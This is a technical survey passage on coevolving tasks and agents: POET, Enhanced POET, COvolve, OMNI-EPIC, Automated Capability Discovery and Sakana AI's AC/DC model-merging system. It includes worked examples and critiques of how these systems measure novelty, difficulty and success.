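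Noise can also hide the fact that one model is better than another. If one model passes each task 95% of the time and another 80% of the time, there is an 87% chance that the weaker model will beat the stronger one on at least one of the 50 tasks. The stronger model then doesn't dominate the weaker one, so an archive like IPCA would keep both, and could also permanently store a test that separated them only by luck.

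Worse, rewarding distinctions can favour bad tests. A pass/fail test can make at most 25 distinctions among ten models, when five pass and five fail. If its results were coin flips, it would still make 22.5 on average. A badly worded question that models answer more or less at random could therefore look like one of the most informative in the archive.

Repeating each task reduces false distinctions. If a distinction counts only when one model passes a task three times in a row and the other fails it three times in a row, the chance of at least one false distinction in a given direction between the two equal models falls from over 99% to about 4% across the 50 tasks. But this triples the number of attempts, and it would miss most of the real differences between the models that pass 95% and 80% of the time.

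## POET and COvolve, where environments grow harder with the agents

De Jong's archives keep a test if it helps distinguish between models. A much looser rule keeps any test that at least one model can pass. Brant and Stanley (2017) tried this rule in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, where they evolved mazes alongside the neural networks that had to solve them.

A network can reproduce if it solves at least one of the current mazes, and a maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it. Neither gains anything by exceeding this threshold, which researchers call a *minimal criterion*. It imitates nature, where an organism need not be the best at anything as long as it survives long enough to reproduce. In the first section's table of four tasks and four models, the rule would drop only the 40-digit factoring, which no model can do. It would keep all four models, even D, which can only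 add.

The mazes grew more complex during the run, and the networks kept solving them. A single run produced a broad range of maze layouts and successful routes, even though the program did not reward novelty or keep an archive of earlier behaviour for comparison.

A maze that no network can solve leaves no offspring, unlike an unbeatable test list in Hillis's system, so the mazes can't become so hard that selection stops. But a maze that every network solves also meets the criterion, so nothing removes a maze for being too easy. The strictness of the criterion therefore matters. Soros, Cheney and Stanley had already identified the criterion as a neglected factor in systems meant to keep evolving new things, in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016).

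Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out two further weaknesses. Once a network has solved a maze, there is no pressure to solve it better. The program also deletes any new maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little training.

### How POET works

POET addresses both weaknesses by training its agents. It evolves obstacle courses and trains a simulated two-legged walker on each one. Each course is an *environment*, meaning a simulated world in which an agent acts, and it serves as a test task.

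The walker is a two-dimensional figure with motors at its hips and knees, controlled by a neural network. It earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it has to reach the far end with a score of at least 230.

The program describes each course with a few numbers, which it can mutate:

| Obstacle | Value when first added | Change per mutation | Maximum |
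|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness of the ground | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

Heights and widths are ranges, from which the program draws the size of each individual stump, gap or step.

A run starts with level ground and an untrained walker. A course can become a parent once its walker scores at least 200 on it. The program makes 512 children by randomly raising or lowering some of the parents' numbers, and gives each child a copy of its parent's walker. It keeps only the children on which this copy scores between 50 and 300 without further training.

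The program then ranks the remaining children by novelty. It treats each course as a list of numbers and measures its average distance to the five most similar courses ever admitted. Starting with the most novel child, it tests every active walker on the course, both with the walker as it is and after one step of training, and gives the course to whichever does best. It then applies the 50-to-300 rule again, in case the course is too easy for one of those walkers. It admits only a few children each time. In the main experiment, POET kept 20 active courses and retired the oldest, with their walkers, to make room. It still compared new courses with the retired ones to avoid rediscovering them.

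The filter is looser than "neither too easy nor too hard" suggests. It admits a course on which the walker already scores 280, even though that score meets POET's own standard for solving a course. Trained walkers can score from about 310 to 350 on level ground, so the upper limit mainly removes courses that are nearly that easy.

POET's preference for novelty tends to make its courses harder, even though it doesn't decide whether a child should be harder or easier than its parent. Every run begins on level ground, so a course unlike all the earlier ones will usually have bigger obstacles or new combinations of them.

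Between rounds of adding new courses, POET trains every walker on its own course. Each training step tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored well. At regular intervals, POET also tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a walker from another course does better than the course's current walker, a copy of the better one replaces it. Wang and colleagues call this *transfer*.

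### Training directly on the hard courses

To check whether the courses were hard, Wang and colleagues took five that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch with the same training method, making five attempts per course. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course.

The walkers had learned to walk to the first serious obstacle and stand still until time ran out. On a course with wide gaps, one slowly lowered a foot into the first gap and balanced there. Standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. A walker that starts trying to jump will mostly fall at first, so its score drops before it can improve. Hillis's networks got stuck in much the same way.

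To test whether a gradual approach would work better, Wang and colleagues trained other walkers on courses that began with level ground and increased the obstacles bit by bit until they matched the target. They graded the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. A standard "hardcore" course for the same walker has stumps of 2, gaps of 3 and roughness of 1. The walkers trained gradually often succeeded on targets that met one condition but failed on those that met two or three.

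Transfer seems to explain much of the difference. In one run, the walker on level ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. A copy moved to a child course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned, after several hundred rounds of training, to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to level ground, where it eventually scored 349. When the researchers switched off transfer and trained the crouching walker for 3,000 rounds, it reached only 309 and never stood up. In three full runs without transfer, POET solved no course that met all three conditions.

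The comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the targets were courses it had already solved. POET can't be aimed at a course chosen in advance, and nobody knows how many of the courses it never reached would have been easy for another method. Walkers on the gradual series also got only as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its ancestors, while POET was training walkers on other courses at the same time and could reuse them. Still, the walkers on the gradual series came nowhere near the hardest targets.

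### Novelty from rankings

The original POET measured a course's novelty by comparing numbers such as stump height and gap width, which works only for courses described by those numbers. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead ranks the walkers on each course and counts a course as new if it puts them in a new order. This idea comes from de Jong and Pollack's distinctions.

The program runs every active and retired walker on the course and ranks them by score. It then spaces the ranks evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Here is an invented example with three walkers, of which C lifts one leg high as it walks:

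| Course | A's score | B's score | C's score | Ranks of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground | 290 | 270 | 240 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 250 | 230 | 200 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 120 | 80 | 210 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 |

C's gait wastes energy on level ground but gets it over stumps. The distance between level ground and high stumps is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. The distance between level ground and the gentle slope is zero, although the slope has a different shape and every walker scores 40 points lower on it. A harder course counts as new only if it is harder for some walkers than for others.

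Before ranking, the program raises very low scores to a floor and lowers very high ones to a ceiling. Without these limits, a course could look new just because the walkers that failed on it ranked in a different order.

On the original type of course, the new measure produced the same variety and difficulty as the old one but needed about 82% more computation. The extra computation seems justified, since the new measure can compare courses of any kind, while the old one was designed by hand for those specific obstacles.

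The researchers also made transfer stricter. To replace a resident walker, a visiting walker had to beat the resident's best score from its last five tests, both before and after a training step. In the original version, visitors had replaced residents in about half of all attempts, often because of a lucky run. The stricter rule cut this to 22% and let the system reach the same difficulty with about 80% of the computation.

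Finally, they replaced the list of obstacles with a small neural network that generates the terrain. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. It starts out simple, producing level or sloping ground. Mutations then add nodes and connections that make the terrain more intricate. In principle, such a network can generate any landscape.

### Counting new courses

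A system like POET has no fixed target against which to score its progress, so Wang and colleagues proposed counting the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker from the run so far, including retired ones, and if the system eventually solves it.

The first condition guards against cycling. Suppose the current walkers have forgotten how to cross wide gaps, and a course with wide gaps now gives them trouble. The course doesn't count as a new challenge if a retired walker can cross it easily. This is a hall of fame in reverse, with old players testing new opponents. The second condition stops a system from raising its count with impossible courses.

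Wang and colleagues ran each version of POET five times for 60,000 rounds. An Enhanced POET run had 40 active courses and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The original POET's count rose about as fast at first but levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count rose in almost a straight line and was still rising at the end, though a little more slowly after 30,000 rounds. The researchers attributed the slowdown to the courses getting harder, so that walkers took longer to master one before POET could make new courses from it.

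Enhanced POET attributes the original version's plateau to its short list of obstacles, which is plausible. But the two versions differ in their novelty measure, transfer rule and terrain, so comparing them can't show how much each change contributed.

ANNECS also doesn't measure how different the new courses are from one another, or how much harder they are. The walkers in these runs tended to be specialists, so a course that combined two familiar obstacles could count as new because no single walker could handle both, even if the system's walkers already had all the necessary skills between them.

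A separate experiment provides evidence that the later courses were harder. From each of five runs, the researchers picked one difficult course from the first tenth, one from the middle and one from the last tenth. They tried to solve these 15 courses with POET's own training method and with PPO, a widely used method for training agents by trial and error. They trained some walkers directly on the finished course and others on a series that raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%. Given as much computation as POET had used to solve each course, these attempts solved some of the early courses but none of the late ones.

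This shows that the late courses were hard to learn, but not that they would distinguish between fully trained walkers well enough to make a good test.

### COvolve's game between two code writers

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) replaces random mutation with a language model. GPT-5.2 writes the environments as Python programs. It also writes the *policies*, the programs that choose an agent's actions, so the agents have no neural network to train.

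Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writer makes several altered versions of an existing policy. The system keeps the one that does best in the latest environment.
2. The system runs every stored policy in every stored environment, 100 times each, and records the success rates in a table.
3. From this table, it works out how often to use each policy.
4. The environment writer makes several altered versions of the latest environment. The system keeps the one in which this mixture of policies does worst.

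Sygkounas and colleagues treat this as a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The policy side wants a high success rate and the environment side wants a low one. If m_ij is the success rate of policy i in environment j, and p_i is the probability of using policy i, the system looks for the probabilities that give the highest value of

min over j of ( p₁m₁ⱼ + p₂m₂ⱼ + … )

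In words, it maximizes the mixture's success rate in its worst environment. Game theorists call a random choice among fixed options a *mixed strategy*. In COvolve, the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and uses it throughout.

Take two policies and two mazes. The old policy solves maze 1 every time and maze 2 in 20% of attempts. The new policy, written for maze 2, solves it in 80% of attempts but has become worse at maze 1, which it solves in only 40%. If the agent uses the old policy with probability p, its success rate is 40 + 60p percent in maze 1 and 80 − 60p percent in maze 2. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1/3:

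| Choice of policy | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Average | Worst maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the old one | 100% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Always the new one | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Each half the time | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| The old one a third of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A system that kept only the new policy would have lost most of its ability in maze 1. The mixture recovers some of that ability by sometimes using the old policy. No policy has learned anything in the process. An agent that could recognise the mazes would do much better by using the old policy in maze 1 and the new one in maze 2.

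The mixture also affects which environment comes next. Suppose the environment writer offers two candidates:

| Candidate | Old policy | New policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze X | 90% | 10% | 37% |
| Maze Y | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Maze X looks harder when the system tests only the new policy, so the system would choose it. The next policy would then have to relearn something the old one could already do, which is how cycling starts. Maze Y is harder for the mixture of the two policies, and it challenges both.

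If one of the stored mazes were impossible, every policy would score zero in it. The worst result would then be zero for every mixture, so the calculation would no longer favour one mixture over another. The system would also favour such a maze over any that the policies could sometimes solve.

COvolve therefore gives the environment writer ready-made checks that it is not allowed to change. In grid mazes, a search program confirms that the agent can reach the goal and the keys it needs. In open arenas, another search confirms that there is a wide enough path between the obstacles. Simulated traffic is harder to check this way, so the instructions ban buses and trucks, which might block the road, and forbid collisions that the driver could not avoid.

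### COvolve's results

Sygkounas and colleagues tried COvolve in three domains. In MiniGrid, an agent crosses a grid, collecting keys to open locked doors. In a two-dimensional arena built with the game library PyGame, a disc must reach a goal without hitting rectangular obstacles. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car follows a set route through a town.

The environments grew harder in all three. The mazes went from empty grids to dense walls with several locked doors that had to be opened in order. The arenas filled with narrow corridors and long detours. The car started on empty roads and ended up among pedestrians, badly parked cars and drivers who braked for no reason.

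The researchers compared COvolve's mixture with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all the policies. The latest policy often did worse in earlier environments, while COvolve's mixture continued to perform well across the archive. When the mixture used more than one policy, it also had a higher average success rate than the latest policy.

The higher average is not very impressive, because a mixture's average always lies between the averages of its policies and so can never beat the best of them. Picking the stored policy with the best average would have done at least as well by that measure. In the main MiniGrid run, the latest policy had the best average, and the same was true in the arena in a second run. The mixture's advantage is a better result in the worst environment, as in the two-maze example.

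They also tested the policies in standard environments from outside the loop. The figures are average success rates over two runs:

| Environment | Latest policy | Equal mixture | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| MiniGrid, door and key | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| MiniGrid, locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| CARLA, a second town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

The policies clearly work outside the environments they were trained in. But the three mazes are much simpler than the evolved ones, and the latest policy already solves them every time, so they can't show whether the mixture helps. In the second town, the mixture leads by nine percentage points, but that could easily be chance, since there were only two runs and success rates varied by 5 to 9 points between them.

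The gradual build-up mattered. When the language model had to write a policy for the hardest environment in each domain without seeing the easier ones first, it failed every time, just as POET's walkers had. Standard methods for training neural networks also failed on later environments. In MiniGrid, the better of two methods solved the first environment in 68.5% of attempts and a later one in none. In the arena, the better method fell from 88% in the first environment to 22.5% in the third and zero in the seventh. However, these networks had to learn everything by trial and error, while GPT-5.2 started with a lot of knowledge about finding paths through mazes.

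When the researchers replaced GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4.1, the environments were simpler and the policies weaker. How hard the tasks become therefore depends on both the language model that writes them and the policies that have to solve them.

### The limits of a fixed space

The original POET could only make stumps taller and gaps wider up to a maximum, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that it could eventually "max out" the difficulty. The walker's body was also fixed, so some gaps would always be too wide for it to jump. Enhanced POET removed the limits on the terrain but kept the fixed body. They expected its count of new environments created and solved to level off eventually too, once the walker could not physically cross anything new.

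A Python program can describe almost any task, far more than a list of obstacles can, but COvolve's instructions exclude most of them. A MiniGrid maze can have at most six doors. The arena's instructions encourage new difficulties as long as the agent still only has to reach a goal, and they rule out keys, doors and coloured objects. The car always drives the same loop. These restrictions also make the automatic checks possible, because a program that searches for a path can confirm that a maze has a solution but can't judge an entirely new kind of task.

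COvolve's best maze policy shows how a fixed type of task can run out of new things to test. The policy plans a route with A*, a standard search algorithm, using the agent's position, the key it holds and which doors are open. Once a program can do that correctly, adding walls and doors mostly makes the search longer. This may be why the latest MiniGrid policy forgot so little. Its success rate might still fall in bigger mazes if the planner ran out of time, but that would reflect the size of the maze more than a need for new skills.

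POET has the stronger method for producing variety because it explicitly prefers courses that differ from earlier ones. COvolve picks whichever candidate environment gives the lowest success rate, even if it closely resembles the last one. Sygkounas and colleagues leave better checks on diversity to future work. Their best maze and driving policies come from the tenth round, which is too early to tell whether the difficulty would have kept rising.

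Moving a system to another domain gives it new kinds of tasks, but someone has to set up that domain. Dharna, in *Control and Creation*, adapted POET to produce levels for several video games along with agents that play them. Each game has its own rules, and POET can change the levels but can't invent a new game. Enhanced POET's ranking measure could compare tasks from different games, since it needs only the agents' scores. But each agent must be able to attempt every task to get those scores, and a walker can't play a video game. A language model can at least attempt any task that someone can put into words.

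## Automated Capability Discovery, a growing test archive for a fixed model

Language models can also write such tasks. POET's original task writer could only adjust a list of obstacles, but a language model can write a Sudoku, a contract dispute and a program to debug in the same run. This variety makes it harder to decide which new tasks are worth keeping.

### Asking a model what is interesting

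*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write tasks for a simulated robot that can drive, turn and jump. The model describes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes Python code that builds the bridge, rewards the robot for progress and checks whether it got across.

The task archive stores the description and code of each task, including tasks the robot failed to learn. To get a new task, the system picks an archived task at random, retrieves the most similar ones and gives them to the language model as examples. In one run the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both. When the robot failed on terrain with obstacles, the model wrote a version with fewer of them.

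Without some check, the model could generate a task in which the robot kicks a ball into a goal, then one with the goal slightly to the left, and so on. Each task is learnable and technically new, and researchers have struggled to write a formula that excludes such variations without causing other problems. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to filter them out instead, on the theory that it has learned people's sense of what is interesting from its training text. The model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards the task if the model rates it uninteresting.

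This seems to help. When Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or the judgements of interest, the tasks were less varied, though they ran each version only three times. They also counted the new tasks that the system created and solved, as Enhanced POET does, but included only those that a language model judged interesting. The full system also had the highest count, but this is less impressive because it had already used a language model to filter out uninteresting tasks.

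### From proposal to archive

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) replaced the robot with a language model. In this system, ACD, one model writes tasks and another attempts them, or the same model does both. The models stay fixed during the run.

The task writer produces *task families*. Each is a short Python program containing two similar tasks, their instructions and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first families are trivial. In one, the model must repeat "Hello, world!" exactly, and the scoring function checks whether its output matches. For a task with no single right answer, such as writing a short story, the scoring function can use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to judge the result.

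One family in the archive tests whether a model can edit text in several steps. A family like this gets there as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The writer sees the code of an earlier family that the tested model solved, along with summaries of about ten others. It proposes something different, names the ability it wants to measure and writes the program.
2. **Correction.** ACD runs the program on the tested model and shows the writer the result. The writer checks for bugs, unclear instructions, leaked answers and ways to succeed by accident. It can revise the family up to five times.
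3. **Novelty check.** ACD converts a summary of the family into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the five archived families with the most similar embeddings. GPT-4o then decides whether the new family is "interestingly new". It can consider the subject, the difficulty, the ability being measured and whether the tested model succeeded.
4. **Scoring.** The tested model makes five attempts, reasoning in writing before each answer. ACD counts the family as solved if at least 60% of the attempts succeed, and stores it either way.

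In the text-editing task, the model has to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The", and Lu and colleagues present this as a surprising failure to follow simple instructions.

But the second step turns "dog" into "Dog", so a case-sensitive search for "dog" in the third step finds nothing. A Python program that followed the instructions literally would return exactly what GPT-4o wrote. Most people would still expect a cat in the answer, but the task is ambiguous, and the writer's checks missed the ambiguity.

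### What the archives contain

Lu and colleagues tried three pairings of models, with 5,000 proposals each. Besides GPT-4o, they used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. A clustering program grouped the families by subject. The pass rates below combine the results for all the clusters:

| Task writer | Model tested | Families kept | Clusters | Families solved |
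|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 90% |

The first run cost about $450, or 34 cents per family kept. According to the automatic scores, GPT-4o solved every family in the clusters on legal texts, recipes, dialogue and metaphors. It did worst on advanced mathematics, at 55%, and on puzzles, at 70%. When GPT-4o wrote tasks for Llama, the subjects were similar, but Llama solved only 28% of the puzzles.

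The researchers also used the archive as an ordinary fixed benchmark, giving Llama the 1,330 families from GPT-4o's test of itself. Llama did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks that required several steps of reasoning, but the gap was smaller in creative writing.

ACD adapts difficulty only loosely. The model that writes the tasks sees how the tested model did and can make the tasks harder or easier, but its instructions set no target pass rate. It is told to write varied tasks and to look for ones that reveal surprising abilities or failures, so it is not very strange that GPT-4o solved nearly 90% of the tasks it wrote for itself.

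### The surprising successes and failures

ACD is meant to find things that people would not think to test, so its surprising results matter more than its averages. These results were hard to pick out automatically. Survey participants found about 37% of results surprising, too many to be useful, and the language model's own choices often seemed wrong to the researchers, who eventually chose the examples by hand.

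Some of the findings hold up well. Asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12, but it correctly described the creases left in a square of paper after a series of folds. Llama failed to rotate a three-by-three grid, and on a logic puzzle it repeated the same two deductions until it ran out of space.

Other examples are weaker. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved a new 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a puzzle about five neighbours and their pets, and that they could not find this variant online. The version they print has 15 clues, which match those in a puzzle that *Life International* published in 1962, so GPT-4o had very likely seen the answer.

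In another task counted as a success, GPT-4o had to work out the shape of a solid object from its front, side and top views. The front view is a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, but the side view is only 5 units high instead of 7, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a plain pyramid, which would not look like a square with a triangle on top from any side.

The examples that Claude wrote have a different problem, which is that some printed answers don't match their questions. One task asks for a cipher that replaces letters with colour words, but GPT-4o's printed answer uses animals. The paper lists this as a failure, but two of its listed successes are also mismatched. A question about the invented language Lojban has an answer about Ithkuil, a different invented language, and a question about a species called Resonants has an answer about Chromavores. Each family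 contains two tasks, so the printed answers may belong to the other task in the family. If so, GPT-4o may have followed the cipher instructions correctly.

### Comparing the scores with human judgements

Lu and colleagues paid people to review the results of GPT-4o's test of itself. The reviewers had used language models before. The paper doesn't say how many judgements were collected, but each cost 25 cents and the total cost was $329.25, so there were at most about 1,300.

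The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. However, they were asked only whether the instructions made sense and fitted the stated ability, not whether the task had a solution or the scoring function was right. The text-editing task could therefore easily have passed.

They also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct:

| | People judged it correct | People judged it incorrect |
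|---|---|---|
| **Automatic score: correct** | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| **Automatic score: incorrect** | 6.4% | 4.5% |

People agreed with 81% of the automatic passes, and the automatic scoring passed 92% of the answers that people considered correct. Together, these figures give an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. An earlier version of the work, *Beyond Benchmarking*, reported an F1 score of 0.9.

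An F1 of 0.86 is easy to reach when most answers are correct. A scoring function that passed every answer would get 0.88 on the same data. F1 also ignores the bottom right cell of the table, which counts the failures identified by both people and the automatic scoring. The automatic scoring caught only about a fifth of the answers that people considered wrong, and people agreed with only 41% of the failures it recorded.

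The people may have been wrong in many of these cases, since they had two minutes per task and some tasks required specialist knowledge. But the automatic scoring also made clear mistakes. It failed GPT-4o for correctly giving 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. It also rejected a correct volume for a cone with its top cut off. That task asked for detailed working, but ACD scores only the text after the word "Answer", so the judge may not have received the working.

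The disagreement was worst on the hardest tasks. Participants judged that GPT-4o succeeded much less often on tasks they rated as more difficult, but the automatic success rate barely changed. ACD's scores might therefore not show when tasks become too hard for a model, which is the most important information for a system that adapts difficulty.

### The writer's influence on the map

When Claude replaced GPT-4o as the task writer, the archive more than doubled. GPT-4o still judged novelty, so a more lenient judge can't explain the difference. Claude's tasks covered many of the same areas but often combined distant subjects, such as quantum physics with music, storytelling or linguistics. Nine of the 46 cluster names include the word "quantum".

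A new combination of subjects doesn't necessarily test a new ability. Composing a quantum-inspired melody and writing a quantum-inspired story may both mostly test whether a model can write fluently about quantum physics. According to the automatic scores, GPT-4o solved about the same share of Claude's tasks as of its own, so Claude's bigger archive did not expose weaknesses at a higher rate.

The same problem affects the evidence that ACD keeps finding new abilities. About 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the novelty check at the end of its 5,000 rounds, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the system had not uncovered everything GPT-4o could do. But a model can keep proposing tests on new subjects long after it has run out of new abilities to test.

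Three shorter runs with different random choices produced similar spreads of tasks, which the researchers call a stable "capability signature" of the model. The signature depends as much on the model writing the tasks as on the model being tested, since the map of GPT-4o's capabilities was very different when Claude wrote the tasks. The researchers recommend using several writers to cover more ground, which would also help with shared blind spots. In the first run, GPT-4o wrote the tasks, answered them, decided which were new and judged the free-form answers, so if it misunderstood a topic, it could have written a wrong answer key and then given answers that matched it.

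### Half of a coevolving system

ACD's task archive grows, but the model it tests, GPT-4o, stayed the same through all 5,000 rounds. It therefore could not lose old abilities or start cycling, and results from early and late in the run are comparable. This is an advantage for someone who wants to know what a particular model can and can't do.

Because the model is fixed, easier tasks can't prepare it for harder ones the way they prepared POET's walkers. ACD builds on families that the model has solved, but the model learns nothing from solving them. If it can't do a certain kind of arithmetic at the start, it still can't at the end, however many easier versions the writer adds.

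Because ACD tests only one model, it can't choose tasks by how they separate or rank models, as DELPHI and Enhanced POET do. It has to judge novelty largely from the text of the task. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes ACE, another system for mapping a single model's abilities. ACE uses language models to draw up a hierarchy of abilities, then chooses which ones to test based on the model's results so far.

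ACD's task writer can also work with a changing group of models. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses much of the task writer's prompt in AC/DC, a system that evolves language models and tasks together.

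## AC/DC, a system that evolves language models and tasks together

AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities) has a task writer much like ACD's but also changes the models. Andrew Dai, Boris Meinardus and three colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI built the system and described it in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*.

AC/DC works with 16 models and up to 250 active tasks. In each generation it makes eight new models by combining existing ones, tests them on the active tasks and keeps 16 of the 24. Every five generations it also writes new tasks, which it makes harder or easier depending on how many models pass the old ones.

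AC/DC's developers use the tasks to look for a group of small models that can do more together than one large model can. They did not design the tasks as a benchmark, but the archive records which tasks a changing population of language models could do. That makes AC/DC a good test of whether the loop in the first section could produce a benchmark.

### Merging two models

A run starts with at least three seed models that share a base model. For Qwen2, a family of open models, the seeds are a general assistant, a maths model and a coding model, each with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output. Other people had already made each seed by fine-tuning the base model, which means training it further on selected text. This changed its parameters.

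AC/DC doesn't train its models. It makes a new one by merging the parameters of two parents, using a formula from an earlier Sakana AI system that Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*. If θ stands for all of a model's parameters, the difference between a parent and the base model is the parent's *task vector*:

τ = θ − θ_base

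The child is the base model plus a share of each parent's task vector:

θ_child = θ_base + [ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] τ₁ + [ω₂ / (ω₁ + ω₂)] τ₂

AC/DC draws the weights ω₁ and ω₂ at random for each merge. For example, if a parameter is 2.0 in the base model, 2.6 in the maths model and 1.8 in the coding model, its task vector entries are +0.6 and −0.2. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the child's value is 2.0 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 2.4.

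The two shares always add up to 1, so the base model cancels out of the formula and the child is a weighted average of its parents. Here, 0.75 × 2.6 + 0.25 × 1.8 is also 2.4. The base model still matters because averaging two models usually works only if their parameters are similar. AC/DC's developers found that even some models with the same base merge badly.

Kuroki and colleagues also allow negative weights, to give the search more freedom. With weights of 0.9 and −0.3, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, and the child's value is 3.0, which is outside the range between its parents' values. Dividing by the sum of the weights is meant to keep the results from becoming extreme, but it can't if the weights nearly cancel. Weights of 0.9 and −0.8 would give the child a value of 9.0.

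Merging alone can reach only a narrow range of models. Every descendant of three seed models is a weighted sum of those seeds, with weights that add up to 1. So two numbers are enough to specify any model that merging can produce, even though each model has 7 billion parameters.

### Changing the strength of a model's channels

To get beyond these combinations, AC/DC also mutates the merged models. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables called weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A standard technique, *singular value decomposition*, splits a matrix into separate channels. Each channel responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output, and a number called its *singular value* gives its strength. In symbols,

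W = U Σ Vᵀ

where V holds the input patterns, U holds the output patterns and Σ holds the singular values. AC/DC adds a small random number to each of the 256 largest singular values and then puts the matrix back together. The patterns stay the same, but some become stronger and others weaker.

A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 16 million parameters, and this kind of mutation changes them all using only 256 random numbers. Kuroki and colleagues also tried adding separate noise to each parameter, but found that it gave the search too much freedom and led to overfitting.

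Their own mutation decomposed only the task vector and multiplied its singular values by random factors, which changes how strongly a model expresses what it learned in fine-tuning. AC/DC decomposes the whole matrix, so it can also strengthen or weaken what the base model learned in its original training.

Neither merging nor mutation exposes a model to new text. AC/DC's developers acknowledge that the models mostly gain skills by combining the seed models' skills, which limits how far they can improve. The tasks in AC/DC only determine which models survive, whereas POET's walkers learned from their courses.

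### Removing incoherent models

Some merges damage a model so badly that it produces nonsense. AC/DC therefore has a language model judge whether each new model's answers to three random tasks are gibberish. The judge's instructions are to look for jumbled words, endless repetition, empty answers and replies that ignore the task. The answers don't have to be correct. This check is a minimal criterion for models, like the requirement in Brant and Stanley's maze experiments that a network solve at least one maze.

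The developers worry that without this filter, incoherent models could spread through the population because their random output sometimes matches the right answer. This could easily happen with multiple-choice questions. For example, one seed task is a legal question whose answer is C, so a broken model that always replied "C" would pass it.

Three answers are a small sample, though. A model that produces nonsense on one task in five has a 51% chance (0.8³) of producing none on three random tasks.

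### Dominated Novelty Search

AC/DC keeps 16 of the remaining models. It always keeps the model that passes the largest number of active tasks, and it ranks the others by *Dominated Novelty Search*, a quality-diversity method that favours models with abilities that better models lack.

According to the appendix, AC/DC scores a model by first finding every model that passes more tasks. For each of these stronger models, it calculates the percentage of all tasks that the scored model passes and the stronger one fails. The score is the average of the three lowest percentages, or of all of them if there are fewer than three. If no model passes more tasks, the score is 999.

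Suppose three models take five tasks, all with equal weight:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 4 | 999 |
| Model 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 | 0 |
| Model 3 | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | 2 | 30 |

Only model 1 is stronger than model 2, and it passes every task that model 2 passes, so model 2 scores 0. Models 1 and 2 are both stronger than model 3. Model 3 passes one task that model 1 fails (20% of the tasks) and two that model 2 fails (40%), so it scores the average, 30. If there is room for two models, AC/DC keeps models 1 and 3, even though model 2 passes more tasks than model 3.

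The benefit is higher *Coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one model in the group passes. Models 1 and 3 together have a Coverage of 100%, compared with 80% for models 1 and 2. Rosin and Belew's fitness sharing, which divides each task's point among the models that pass it, would have tied models 2 and 3 at 1.5 points each.

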